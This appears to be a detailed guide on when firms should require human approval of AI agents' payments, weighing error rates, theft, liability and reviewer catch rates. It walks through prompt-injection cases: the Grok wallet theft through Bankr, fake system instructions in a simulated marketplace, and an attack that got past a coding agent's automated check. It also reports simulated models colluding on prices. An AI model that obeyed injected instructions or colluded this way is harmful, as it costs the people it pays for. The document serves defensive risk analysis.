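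One month of the example firm's payments would give a rough estimate of the agent's error rate. If the true rate is 0.5%, a sample of 10,000 payments would usually contain between 36 and 64 mistakes, so the estimate would fall between 0.36% and 0.64%. If employees make mistakes on 0.4% of payments, the firm would need about 35,000 payments, or three and a half months' worth, to tell the agent's higher rate from chance.

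Whether a firm should give the work to an agent depends on the difference between the two error rates. Employees with an error rate of 0.4% and the same average loss per mistake would cost the firm $3,184 a month in mistakes, compared with $3,980 for the agent, so using the agent adds only $796 a month. The decision to review depends on the agent's full 0.5% error rate, because a reviewer can also stop mistakes that an employee would have made.

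### Better models and the largest losses

A lower average loss does not guarantee a smaller worst loss, as the results for the 15 businesses (five per model) show.

| Model | Sales | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $311 |

Fable 5.2 lost less than Gemini 4 Neon on average but had the largest single loss, $503, from a business selling same-day funeral programmes. That business took in $338 in sales, so it must have spent about $840 of its $1,000. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, partly because it did little. Faisal notes that it spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned away customers it could have served. Five businesses per model is too few to rank the models reliably.

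Published scores often hide bad runs. The main score in *Vending-Bench 2*, a newer version of the vending simulation, averages five simulated years per model, according to Epoch AI. In another simulation, where models ran a startup for 500 days, three of fourteen models finished their best run with more than the $1 million they started with, and the top one reached $47.15 million, according to The Decoder. Someone deciding how much money to entrust to an agent would learn more from its worst run. In the original vending test, some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went off course and rarely recovered, according to Steel.dev.

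Better models can reduce the average loss without reducing the largest losses, because the two often have different causes. Common mistakes, such as selling below cost, show up quickly, and developers can fix them with better training or tools. Rare mistakes depend on circumstances that may never come up in testing. In Project Vend, an engineer proposed a contract to buy 400 pounds of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The contract was worth about $260, far below the example firm's break-even payment, but breaking a law can cost much more than the contract is worth.

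Newer models can also create legal risks of this kind. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulation in which three models from 2026 ran rival vending machines and began coordinating their prices by email. Price-fixing agreements between real firms are generally illegal, and reviewing supplier payments would not reveal them.

Firms may also respond to a better agent by trusting it with larger payments. If a new model makes a tenth as many mistakes and the firm lets it make payments ten times as large, the average loss stays the same, but the worst single loss is ten times as large.

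Copies of one model can also make the same mistake together. The example firm makes 100 payments of $10,000 a month, each with a 0.5% chance of a mistake that loses $4,000. If the mistakes are independent, the firm loses $2,000 a month on average and has five or more mistakes in a month about once in 500 years. If every copy of the agent misreads invoices in the same way, so that all 100 payments are either right or wrong together, the average loss is still $2,000 a month, but about once in 17 years the firm loses $400,000 in a single month. A model with a tenth of the error rate would make such a month ten times rarer, but the loss would still be $400,000.

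The truth lies between these two cases. Anthropic said that Seymour Cash had many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model, and neither caught the problem with the onion contract. But copies of a model do not always behave alike. Fable 5.2's five businesses lost between $95 and $503, and runs of the same model in the vending simulation could end in profit or collapse. Copies seem more likely to fail together when the cause is something they share, such as a tendency to please customers or a badly written instruction, than when it depends on the history of one run.

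A firm can estimate how much the mistakes of the agent's copies overlap by running the agent twice, separately, on the same invoices it uses to measure accuracy. Copies would probably share the mistakes that appear in both runs. If most mistakes recur, the firm should plan for months in which many payments go wrong at once, even if its average loss is small.

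## Estimate losses from theft and manipulation

The worked example assumes that the agent makes mistakes equally often on $100 and $10,000 payments. Thieves, however, look for the largest sum an agent can move and the weakest check on it, so the chance of a theft rises with the agent's spending power. A theft also usually costs the firm the whole payment, while an average mistake costs it 40%.

### Why past losses are a poor guide

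A firm can estimate its agent's error rate from last quarter's invoices because next quarter's will be similar. Past thefts are a weaker guide to future ones, since thieves learn new methods and move to better targets. In an example from outside AI, Fortune (2026) reports that Coldcard, a device for storing bitcoin, generated its owners' recovery phrases using a shortcut that made them predictable. Once attackers learned this, they could guess phrases on their own computers and empty wallets without touching the devices. An estimate based on Coldcard's earlier record would have put the chance of loss far too low.

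The record of past thefts can also leave out the largest loss. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket users' funds stolen, again* includes a report that an attacker took about $6.3 billion from the crypto exchange Binance, the largest crypto theft so far. An average of earlier thefts would not have predicted a loss of that size.

An agent's clean record has the same weakness. If an agent with a $100 limit goes a year without a theft, the firm has learned little about what would happen with a $100,000 limit, because few thieves would bother with the smaller sum. The journalists who talked Project Vend's shop into giving away its stock wanted a newspaper story, but an agent that pays a large firm's bills would attract professional thieves.

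### The theft from Grok's wallet

On 4 May 2026, an attacker took crypto tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. The transfer went through Bankr, a service whose bot moves tokens in response to plain-language requests, including posts on X.

Nobody set out to give Grok money to spend. Bankr's developer, quoted in CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, explained that Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. No one at xAI administered Grok's wallet, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. Grok held no keys and could only write posts, but Bankr's bot could move the money and treated Grok's posts as orders from the wallet's owner.

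The attacker first gave the wallet a membership token that expanded its transfer permissions. The attacker then sent an encoded message, which Grok decoded in a public reply. The decoded text was a transfer order addressed to Bankr's bot, which sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens.

Reports value the stolen tokens at between $150,000 and about $200,000. The higher figure is from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*. The best estimate is probably $174,570, which the security firm SlowMist calculated from the price at the time of the theft, according to BitcoinWorld's *SlowMist Reports $174K AI Agent Exploit on Base Chain*. BeInCrypto also puts the value at that time near $174,000, though its headline gives a lower figure.

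Bankr said the attacker returned 80% of the money, and SlowMist said 80 to 88%. On SlowMist's figures, $21,000 to $35,000 was not returned. The token's holders and Bankr disagreed about whether the rest was stolen or was an informal reward for exposing the flaw. A group of holders said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after they obtained his personal details. A firm should not plan on recovering that much from a thief it cannot identify.

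Reviewing the payment afterwards would have been too late. The attacker sold the tokens almost immediately, and their X account disappeared within minutes, according to Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet*. CryptoSlate lists human confirmation, spending limits and a list of approved recipients as controls that would have changed the outcome. A person asked to confirm a $174,000 transfer to a stranger would very likely have refused.

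Confirmation prevents this kind of theft, though, only if the request reaches a person somewhere the agent cannot reply. If Bankr had sent the request to the X account that controlled the wallet, Grok would have answered it, and the attacker could have tricked Grok again. A list of approved recipients would also have stopped this transfer, without needing a person at the moment of payment.

An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack. The block disappeared when the developers rewrote the agent, and they restored it after the theft. Any record of safe operation by the earlier version was therefore no evidence that the new one was safe.

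### How much the model matters

Publicly reported thefts from agents are too few to give a rate, so the best numbers come from simulations. In November 2025 Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* described a simulated market in which 100 buying agents dealt with 300 selling agents. Each buying agent had a customer's request, such as a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating, and searched for businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid.

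The researchers then let sellers write manipulative business descriptions. Some invented awards or reviews, or spread scares about rivals. Others used prompt injection, adding fake system instructions that told buyers whom to choose. The accompanying paper, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), reported almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted everything except the most aggressive injection. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, sent all their payments to the manipulator when its description contained an injection. The two small models also paid more to sellers with fake awards and reviews.

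The same attack therefore took either none or all of a buyer's money, depending on the model. These models are now old, so their ranking is of historical interest. The differences between them still matter to a firm that wants to use a theft rate from someone else's tests, or that switches to a smaller model to save money.

The marketplace tests also used attacks that people had thought of. In a 2026 follow-up, *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues from the same Microsoft group had a model invent about 30,000 bargaining ploys to find attacks that people would not think of. The model drew on 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many on subjects unrelated to trade. One buyer cited a made-up treaty capping the price of coffee beans. They tried the ploys on AI sellers that valued their coffee beans at $4 each, and counted a loss whenever a seller accepted less.

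GPT-5 made no losing deals in 1,000 rounds of trading with a copy of itself without ploys. Against a buyer that used ploys, GPT-5 lost money in 0.5% of interactions, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2% and Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. A firm that tested GPT-5 only against honest partners would have measured a loss rate of zero. The 0.5% may also be too low, because it averages over thousands of ploys, most of which failed, while a thief who found one that worked would use it again.

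### Prompt-injection tests in July 2026

The tests closest to current practice are of coding agents, which read web pages and files from strangers much as a payment agent reads invoices. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both offer an automated check that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests of both checks by Trajectory Labs, an outside company paid by Anthropic. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios containing hidden instructions meant to make the agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking data, committing financial fraud or giving away passwords. It ran each scenario ten times.

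| Model | Successful attacks without the check | Successful attacks with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% (average) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

OpenAI's check stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without Anthropic's check, so these tests provide little evidence of how much protection that check adds.

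Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result and published it while promoting its check. Trajectory Labs guarded against some bias by withholding the scenarios from Anthropic and running GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. It developed the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7. This might have put the newer Claude models at a disadvantage if they share its weaknesses, or helped them if Anthropic has since fixed those weaknesses. The tests left out the protections built into each company's browser extension, and OpenAI updated its check shortly before Anthropic published the results.

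If each attempt were independent, zero successes in 720 attempts would show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are likely to end the same way. If only the 72 different scenarios are counted, the upper limit rises to about 4%. At a firm whose agent receives hundreds of hostile documents a year, that difference could amount to several thefts.

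A later independent result is less reassuring. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, reported on 27 August that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that gets Claude Opus 5 to run harmful code even with the check on. Rehberger claims the attack works 80% of the time. In a few cases, the check blocked the agent's own attempt to stop the code. An agent that runs a thief's code on a machine with access to payments may lose the money, though Rehberger was not attacking a payment system.

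The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs measured how often a fixed set of attacks succeeds, while Rehberger searched for one that works. Real thieves also search for an attack that works, so a firm should treat the average from a fixed set as a lower estimate of its risk.

Developers also learn from attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking Anthropic's check and shared some of its successful attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Apollo had held back, the stronger check caught about half of those the earlier version missed, but it missed about 2% of those the earlier version caught. Because an update may not make an agent safer against every attack, a firm would do well to repeat its own tests after each one.

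### Theft in the worked example

Suppose thieves send the example firm's agent ten false invoices a month, each for $10,000, and the agent pays 2% of them. These numbers are assumptions, though 2% lies between the 0% and 5.83% that Trajectory Labs found for agents with checks. The firm would lose $10,000 about once every five months, or $2,000 a month on average.

Mistakes on the firm's large payments already cost $2,000 a month, so theft doubles the expected loss on them to $4,000. If the reviewer stops half of both the thefts and the mistakes, reviewing the $10,000 payments saves the firm a net $1,800 a month, up from $800. The small payments are still not worth reviewing, because a thief who can ask for $10,000 has no reason to ask for $100.

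Thieves may change their plans once the firm reviews large payments. A false invoice earns a thief, on average,

s × (1 − k) × A

where s is the chance that the agent pays it, k is the reviewer's catch rate and A is the amount. Thieves will keep sending invoices as long as this is more than an invoice costs them to prepare. Assume that cost is $50. Without review, each invoice earns $200. With a reviewer who stops half of them, it earns $100, and the thieves carry on.

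A reviewer who stopped 90% of the false invoices would cut the earnings to $20. Thieves could avoid review by asking for slightly less than $2,000, the firm's review threshold, and earn about $40. Both sums are below $50, so they would give up. The firm's records would then show no thefts and a reviewer who never catches a thief. A manager might conclude that the review was unnecessary and cancel it, and the false invoices would start again.

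If better tools cut a thief's cost per invoice to $30, asking for just under $2,000 would be profitable. Ten such invoices a month would cost the firm $400 on average. If the firm assumed thieves would keep asking for $10,000, it would expect to lose only $200.

A limit on each payment also doesn't stop repeated theft. A thief whose invoice works can send 50 more for $1,999 each and take almost $100,000 without anyone reviewing a payment. To prevent this, the firm needs a second limit on the total the agent can send to new suppliers in a week or a month. This limit takes no reviewer time until the agent reaches it, and it caps the tail loss. Without it, the firm could lose everything in the account the agent pays from. If that account holds $500,000 and a thief empties it once in ten years, the average loss is about $4,200 a month, more than the losses from all of the agent's mistakes combined.

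### Persuasion that breaks no law

Sellers can also cause losses without theft by quoting a high price, answering faster than their rivals or pressing the buying agent to decide quickly. The firm receives what it ordered but pays more than it needed to. Invented awards and reviews are generally illegal, but they affect the firm's accounts in the same way.

In the 2025 marketplace, resistance to manipulation did not protect buyers from this kind of loss. Bansal and colleagues found that every model strongly preferred the first offer. First offers won 60 to 100% of the time and third offers almost never did, which gave sellers who answered quickly a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In Microsoft Research's results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored the fake awards and hidden instructions but still took the first offer 93.3% of the time. A seller with a better price but a slower reply would usually have lost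 the sale.

Newer models also bargained badly. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in 2026, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash along with the older GPT-4.1. Each model acted as a buyer negotiating with an AI seller for up to ten rounds. The buyer had a secret maximum price, the seller had a lower secret minimum, and the seller always opened above the buyer's maximum. The researchers scored each deal as

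(buyer's maximum − price paid) / (buyer's maximum − seller's minimum)

A score of 1 means the buyer got the lowest price the seller would accept, and 0 means it paid its maximum. If the firm would pay up to $10,000 and the supplier would accept $8,000, a score of 0 means paying $10,000. Nearly every negotiation ended in a deal, and every model scored at or near zero on average.

The researchers also measured whether the agents had gathered information and made counteroffers before agreeing. GPT-4.1 did neither adequately in 95% of its negotiations. The three newer models usually did both but still got poor prices about 90% of the time. Explicit instructions to fight for the user's interests raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12, which would save $240 on that $10,000 purchase. When the researchers replaced the ordinary seller with a manipulative one, the newer models refused some deals but did about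 as badly in those they accepted, because their prices were already so poor that the manipulator could take little more.

Other evidence suggests that agents can bargain well. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained students in negotiation exercises from a business school's MBA course. GPT-5 is older than GPT-5.4, so the difference between the two studies' results probably comes more from the exercises than from the models. A firm can't tell from either study what prices its own agent will get, but it can find out by asking a few suppliers for quotes and comparing them with what the agent paid.

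A person who approves payments would rarely notice this loss, because the invoice matches the order, the supplier is real and the price is within budget. The screen doesn't show that another supplier would have charged less. In the break-even condition, the catch rate for such overcharges is close to zero, and more reviews would not help much.

The example firm spends $1.99 million a month, so overpaying by 1% would cost it $19,900, five times the cost of the agent's mistakes. This loss would be in addition to the 20 poor bargains counted among those mistakes, which are isolated cases. Requiring the agent to collect three quotes before buying would address its habit of taking the first offer. The firm could also pay an employee $600 a month to spend ten hours renegotiating with its largest suppliers, which would pay for itself if it cut the firm's spending by 0.03%.

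## Find out who bears the loss

So far, the firm in the worked example has borne the whole loss from every bad payment. In practice, a bank, a merchant or the platform that supplies the agent may bear some of the loss, and a firm pays to prevent only the part it bears itself. Who bears the loss depends mostly on the payment method. The same mistake can cost the buyer the full amount on a bank transfer and nothing on a credit card.

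### Consumer cards and bank transfers

In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account, including debit card purchases, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. Both limit what a consumer can lose to unauthorised payments, typically to $50 on a credit card and to as much as $500 on a debit card, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). A payment by the consumer's own agent often does not count as unauthorised, in which case these limits do not apply.

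Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit, according to the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave a card, a PIN or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Under the Federal Reserve's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation E*, a consumer is therefore "fully liable" when a family member or co-worker with such access goes beyond what the consumer allowed. Goodwin reads the rule as covering AI agents as well, so a shopper whose agent spends $500 when told to spend $50 would bear the loss. But the commentary refers to a "person", and the regulator has not directly addressed purchases that a consumer's agent makes under a standing instruction,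 according to the law firm FBT Gibbons.

Theft through an agent is harder to classify. The Federal Reserve's commentary counts a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the means of access from the consumer by fraud or robbery. That would probably protect a consumer if a thief stole their card details from the agent. In a prompt injection, the thief may never hold the card details, because the consumer's agent makes the payment with access the consumer gave it. A bank could argue that the consumer authorised the agent and must bear the loss.

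Another law firm, Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), warns banks that they may have to pay anyway. Regulation E requires banks to correct "errors", which include incorrect transfers as well as unauthorised ones, and a consumer could argue that an agent's wrong purchase is an incorrect transfer. That argument looks weak when the bank moved exactly the sum the agent requested, but no rule written for agents excludes it.

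Credit cards give consumers a second route to a refund. Under Regulation Z, a payment is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. Even then, the consumer can dispute goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and the merchant usually bears the loss. A merchant with too many disputes risks penalties or losing its payment processor. So if an agent buys the wrong $400 coat with a debit card, the shopper probably bears the loss, but with a credit card they may be able to pass it to the shop.

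The card networks also set rules. Since April 2026, Visa's public rulebook has included provisions for purchases by agents, while Mastercard's public transaction rules still do not mention them, according to FBT Gibbons. Visa requires the company that provides the agent to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. Its rules also make the cardholder responsible "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", according to a newsletter from TinyFish, which sells AI agents. Network rules cannot remove a consumer's rights under federal law, so a cardholder could still dispute a charge under Regulation Z.

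Mastercard disputes depend on older categories that fit agents badly. Card networks distinguish a purchase in which the cardholder takes part from one in which a merchant charges a stored card with permission given earlier. If an agent waits a week for a price to drop and then buys from a shop its user has never visited, the purchase fits neither category.

### Business bank transfers

Regulation E protects only consumers' accounts, so it does not help a firm whose agent pays suppliers. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly identical form, governs commercial payment orders and all wire transfers. A bank and its customer can agree in advance on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a password followed by a one-time code. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer, even if no one at the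 firm authorised it.

An agent that holds the firm's credentials can pass this procedure every time, even when it pays a false invoice. The example firm would then have no claim on its bank and would have to recover the money from whoever received it, which is seldom possible with a thief. So for bank transfers, the earlier assumption about theft is about right, and the firm bears the whole loss.

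The firm can change this by making human approval part of the security procedure. Suppose it agrees with its bank that any transfer above $2,000 needs a named employee to supply a code sent to a device the agent cannot use. If the bank releases a $10,000 payment without the code, it has not followed the procedure and loses its protection. Requiring the same approval only in the firm's own software would stop some bad payments but would give the firm no claim against the bank.

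### Crypto transfers

A stablecoin payment through x402 settles at once, and neither the payer nor the merchant has a right to reverse it. FBT Gibbons notes that such a payment also lacks card dispute rights and Regulation E's protection against unauthorised transfers. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but most do so only when a court or law enforcement asks. The Grok wallet's owners recovered most of their money because the thief chose to return it.

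The decision about approval therefore depends partly on the payment method. If a card dispute would recover 80% of a bad payment on average, paying in stablecoins instead multiplies the buyer's loss by five and cuts the break-even payment to a fifth. A firm that lets its agent choose the cheapest way to pay should include the difference in expected loss when comparing prices.

### Disputes over what the agent was allowed to buy

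When a person shops through a platform's agent, the law mostly settles who pays between the user and the bank, but not between the user and the platform. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a flight with an impossible one-hour connection. The traveller can argue that a usable ticket was an unstated condition of the request, so the agent had no authority to buy this one. The platform can reply that no user can list every condition, and that it cannot run a service if users can later cancel purchases over any unstated preference.

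Goodwin expects courts to apply general legal principles case by case, looking at what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In ordinary agency law, a person has authority to do what they reasonably believe their principal wants. A human travel agent could hardly believe that a customer wanted to miss a flight, so this test favours the customer. The test is hard to apply to an AI agent, though, because a court would have to decide what it means for software to hold a reasonable belief, or whether the test applies at all.

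The answer may not help the traveller much except against the platform. If the payment came from a bank account, Regulation E makes the consumer liable even when the agent exceeded its authority. If the traveller paid by credit card, they could claim that the airline did not deliver what it agreed to, but the airline delivered the ticket it sold. The traveller has a better claim against the platform for breaking its contract or exceeding its authority. Goodwin says following the card networks' rules does not protect a platform from such claims.

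Manipulated agents raise the same problem with more money at stake. In Hogan Lovells' *Agentic payments and the new fraud landscape for retailers*, Greaves and Vandercruyssen describe an agent that is told to buy one brand and picks a convincing copy from a fake shop. The instruction and the payment credentials are valid, but the user never wanted that purchase. They also expect some customers who regret a purchase to claim falsely that the agent acted without being asked. A payment company with no evidence to the contrary may have to refund them even though the goods arrived.

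Better records would settle some of these disputes. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reported from a banking conference in November. Visa requires platforms to keep order confirmations for 120 days, but according to TinyFish, these don't show why the agent chose one product over another. The platform is best placed to explain that choice, but Visa's rules give the platform no role in authorising or settling the payment, according to another issue of the TinyFish newsletter.

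Google's Agent Payments Protocol has the user sign two records, one of the instruction and one of the basket. A signed instruction would not help settle the flight dispute, but a signed basket showing the one-hour connection would give the platform a strong defence, because the traveller had agreed to that ticket.

Fraud and security leaders also disagree about who should be liable when an agent's purchase goes wrong. In the Darwinium survey reported by American Banker, 39% chose the AI company, 20% the customer, 14% the merchant or platform, and 11% the bank or payment processor, while 15% would share liability according to the circumstances. Most of those polled work for organisations that would rather not bear the loss, so the survey is weak evidence of what courts or lawmakers will decide.

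### What providers' contracts exclude

Contracts for business software commonly offer the product without a warranty and cap the supplier's liability at the fees the customer has paid, often over the previous year. AI providers' standard terms generally do the same. Tools meant to limit spending can carry similar exclusions. Visa's product terms for business payment controls, for example, exclude liability if the controls fail to block a transaction that breaks the customer's own rules.

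Suppose the example firm pays its AI provider $1,000 a month, and the contract caps the provider's liability at a year's fees. If a thief tricks the agent into emptying the firm's $500,000 account, the firm can recover at most $12,000 from the provider, and only if it can show that the provider is at fault. The firm loses the other $488,000 unless someone else has to cover it.

The cap gives the firm a strong reason to require approval, and the firm is well placed to do so because it knows its suppliers and what it meant to buy. The provider has much less reason to build good approval tools or make them the default. An approval step that prevents a $500,000 theft saves the provider at most $12,000, and the provider may lose customers if the step slows the product. Yet the provider knows more about how often its agent fails, since it sees the results across many firms.

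Customers with enough bargaining power can change these terms. FBT Gibbons advises banks to ask AI platforms for the right to audit them and for indemnities, which are promises to cover specified losses. An indemnity for thefts through prompt injection, for example, would give the platform a direct financial reason to prevent them. A small firm that clicks to accept standard terms will rarely get one.

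### The worked example with a smaller share of the loss

If the firm recovers 80% of each loss from merchants or its provider, it bears only 20%, so the break-even payment is five times as large. It rises from $800 to $4,000 if a bad payment loses its full value, and from $2,000 to $10,000 for the average mistake.

The last column of the table counts thefts as well as mistakes.

| Firm's share of each loss | Break-even payment if the whole payment is lost | Break-even payment for the average mistake | Firm's monthly gain from reviewing the $10,000 payments |
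|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $800 | $2,000 | $1,800 |
| 20% | $4,000 | $10,000 | $200 |
| 10% | $8,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| 5% | $16,000 | $40,000 | −$100 |

The reviews prevent $2,000 of losses a month and cost $200, whatever share of the losses the firm bears. A firm that bears 5% saves only $100 a month, so from its own point of view it would be right to cancel the reviews. Insurance can also lower the firm's share.

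A higher threshold also lets thieves request more money without review. If the firm considered only mistakes when setting the threshold, it would stop reviewing payments below $10,000. A thief could then request $9,900 and earn an average of $198 per invoice, instead of $40 under the old $2,000 threshold.

### When the party that pays asks for approval

A company that absorbs losses has reason to make other people take care. In April 2026, American Express announced that it would cover mistaken purchases by AI agents (Fortune, 2026). Tearsheet's *Micro Case Study* describes a user who asks for a quiet hotel room under $250 and gets one beside a busy street. This is close to the flight case, and American Express has offered to pay where the law leaves open who bears the loss.

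According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the offer applies only if the customer has authorised a registered agent and the agent has sent the company the customer's authenticated intent. The company described the protection as a future benefit, and in April it was still developing the specifications for registering agents. Gebb of American Express told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that agents can buy only when a cardholder directs it. Merchants can also choose to send the contents of the basket to help with disputes. American Express therefore asks for approval of the instruction and accepts the risk that the agent carries it out badly.

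European banks have joined a stricter Visa programme, which went live in July 2026 with more than 30 card issuers and four merchants. Every agent payment in the programme used a passkey, a login stored on the user's device. Visa says this ties each transaction to a verified user and their explicit instruction. Issuers, which may have to refund unauthorised payments, therefore gain evidence that the user agreed to the payment.

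A company that bears the losses may require too much approval if someone else spends the time on it. Suppose a card company bears 80% of the example firm's losses and could require a person to approve all 9,900 small payments. Those reviews would save the card company about $790 a month and cost the firm $19,800. The card company's main reason not to require them is that the firm can leave. If the card company earns 1% on the firm's $1.99 million of monthly spending, it would risk $19,900 a month in fees to save $790.

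A company can also benefit from requiring approval even if it prevents no bad purchases. Suppose a travel platform has to refund one $500 flight in every 200 because of an impossible connection. If it starts requiring users to approve each itinerary, and approving it makes them bear the loss, the platform saves $2.50 per booking on average. It saves this even if every user taps "approve" without reading the connection time and just as many miss their flights.

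## Measure what a human approver stops

The worked example assumes that a reviewer stops half of the bad payments. Few good measurements of this catch rate exist for agents' payments. The closest large study tested people who approve a coding agent's commands, and its results suggest that half is far too high for someone answering a stream of routine requests.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 reviewers

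In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before running a command that might do harm. Anthropic wanted to know whether its automated check stops dangerous commands more often than the people who answer those requests do. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour the vendor was recording. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary request. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

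The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved, and allowed only 6 that they stopped.

The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue would explain this, but part of the drop may reflect who reached 50 requests, since people who click quickly get there sooner.

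Claude Code's users approve 97% of single requests but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Neither figure measures the share of bad requests or plans that users catch. If 99.5% of an agent's payments are good, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of payments, so a 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness. And a user may reject a plan only because they want the work done another way. Still, the gap suggests that people who readily approve single steps will object to a decision that matters to them.

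Many users avoid approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that switches them off, and nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. A firm that requires approval of every payment should expect its employees to look for similar shortcuts.

### How far the result applies to payments

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result of the tester study, as it did with the prompt-injection tests. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was more cautious. It reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and it called switching to the check "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves.

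Real reviewers of payments could do better or worse than the testers. An employee who approves a false invoice may have to explain it to a manager, which should make real reviewers more careful than testers with nothing of their own at stake. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a thief designs a false invoice to look ordinary.

Anthropic also examined sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This only weakly supports the tester study, because users chose their own mode and people working on riskier systems may prefer to approve by hand.

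Commands are also harder to read than payments, which show an amount and a recipient. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested something closer to a payment. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including buying a $12 travel insurance policy and a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions, and about two thirds refused the insurance and the pass. They spent 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds per decision.

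That catch rate is more than four times the testers'. But more than a third of the actions were bad, the screen described each one in plain language, and nobody made more than 18 decisions. In the worked example, only one payment in 200 is bad, so a reviewer has much less reason to expect a problem.

The same participants refused about 6% of the actions that the task required. If a reviewer in the worked example refused good payments at that rate, and each refusal again lost the firm a profit worth 10% of the payment, the firm would save about 30 cents on bad payments and lose about 59 cents on good ones for every $100 reviewed. No payment would then be large enough to justify review. The actual loss is probably smaller, because a colleague can resubmit a wrongly refused payment.

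### The worked example with the testers' catch rate

Applying the testers' results to payments is only illustrative, but it shows how much the catch rate matters. The break-even payments below use the original assumptions that 0.5% of payments are bad, the firm loses the whole payment, and a review costs $2. The last column uses the firm's later estimate that mistakes and theft cost it $4,000 a month on its $10,000 payments.

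| Reviewer | Share of all bad payments the reviewer stops | Break-even payment | Monthly gain from reviewing the $10,000 payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer assumed so far | 50% | $800 | $1,800 |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | $2,350 | $480 |
| Testers overall | 13.6% | $2,950 | $340 |
| Testers after 50 requests | 5% | $8,000 | $0 |
| Testers added after the automated check | 0.6% | $70,000 | −$180 |
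| A careful reviewer added after the check | 5.5% | $7,300 | $20 |

An employee who reviews only the 100 large payments sees about five a day and should perform more like the testers early in a session. One who reviewed all 10,000 would get through 50 requests in less than two hours. Turan's simulation assumed that reviewers get worse with volume, and the testers' results are evidence that they do. If the catch rate on the large payments fell from 17% to 5% because of the small ones, the firm would lose another $480 a month, plus the cost of the extra reviews.

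The testers stopped 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed, or about 5%. At that rate, a reviewer added after the check would have to review about 35,000 payments, at a cost of $70,000, to stop one more bad one. A careful reviewer who stopped half of what the check missed would need about 3,600 reviews, or $7,300, to stop one. The $70,000 figure is rough because it rests on only six stopped commands. Allowing for chance alone, the true figure could be between about $33,000 and $190,000.

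The check looks like good value if it works as well on payments as on commands, which nobody has shown. It would prevent about $3,560 of the $4,000 monthly loss on the large payments and about $1,760 of the $1,980 loss on the small ones, which are too small for a person to review profitably. At the 0.4% rate of wrong blocks that Anthropic measured on its employees' ordinary work, it would stop about 40 good payments a month, and having a person clear them would cost about $80.

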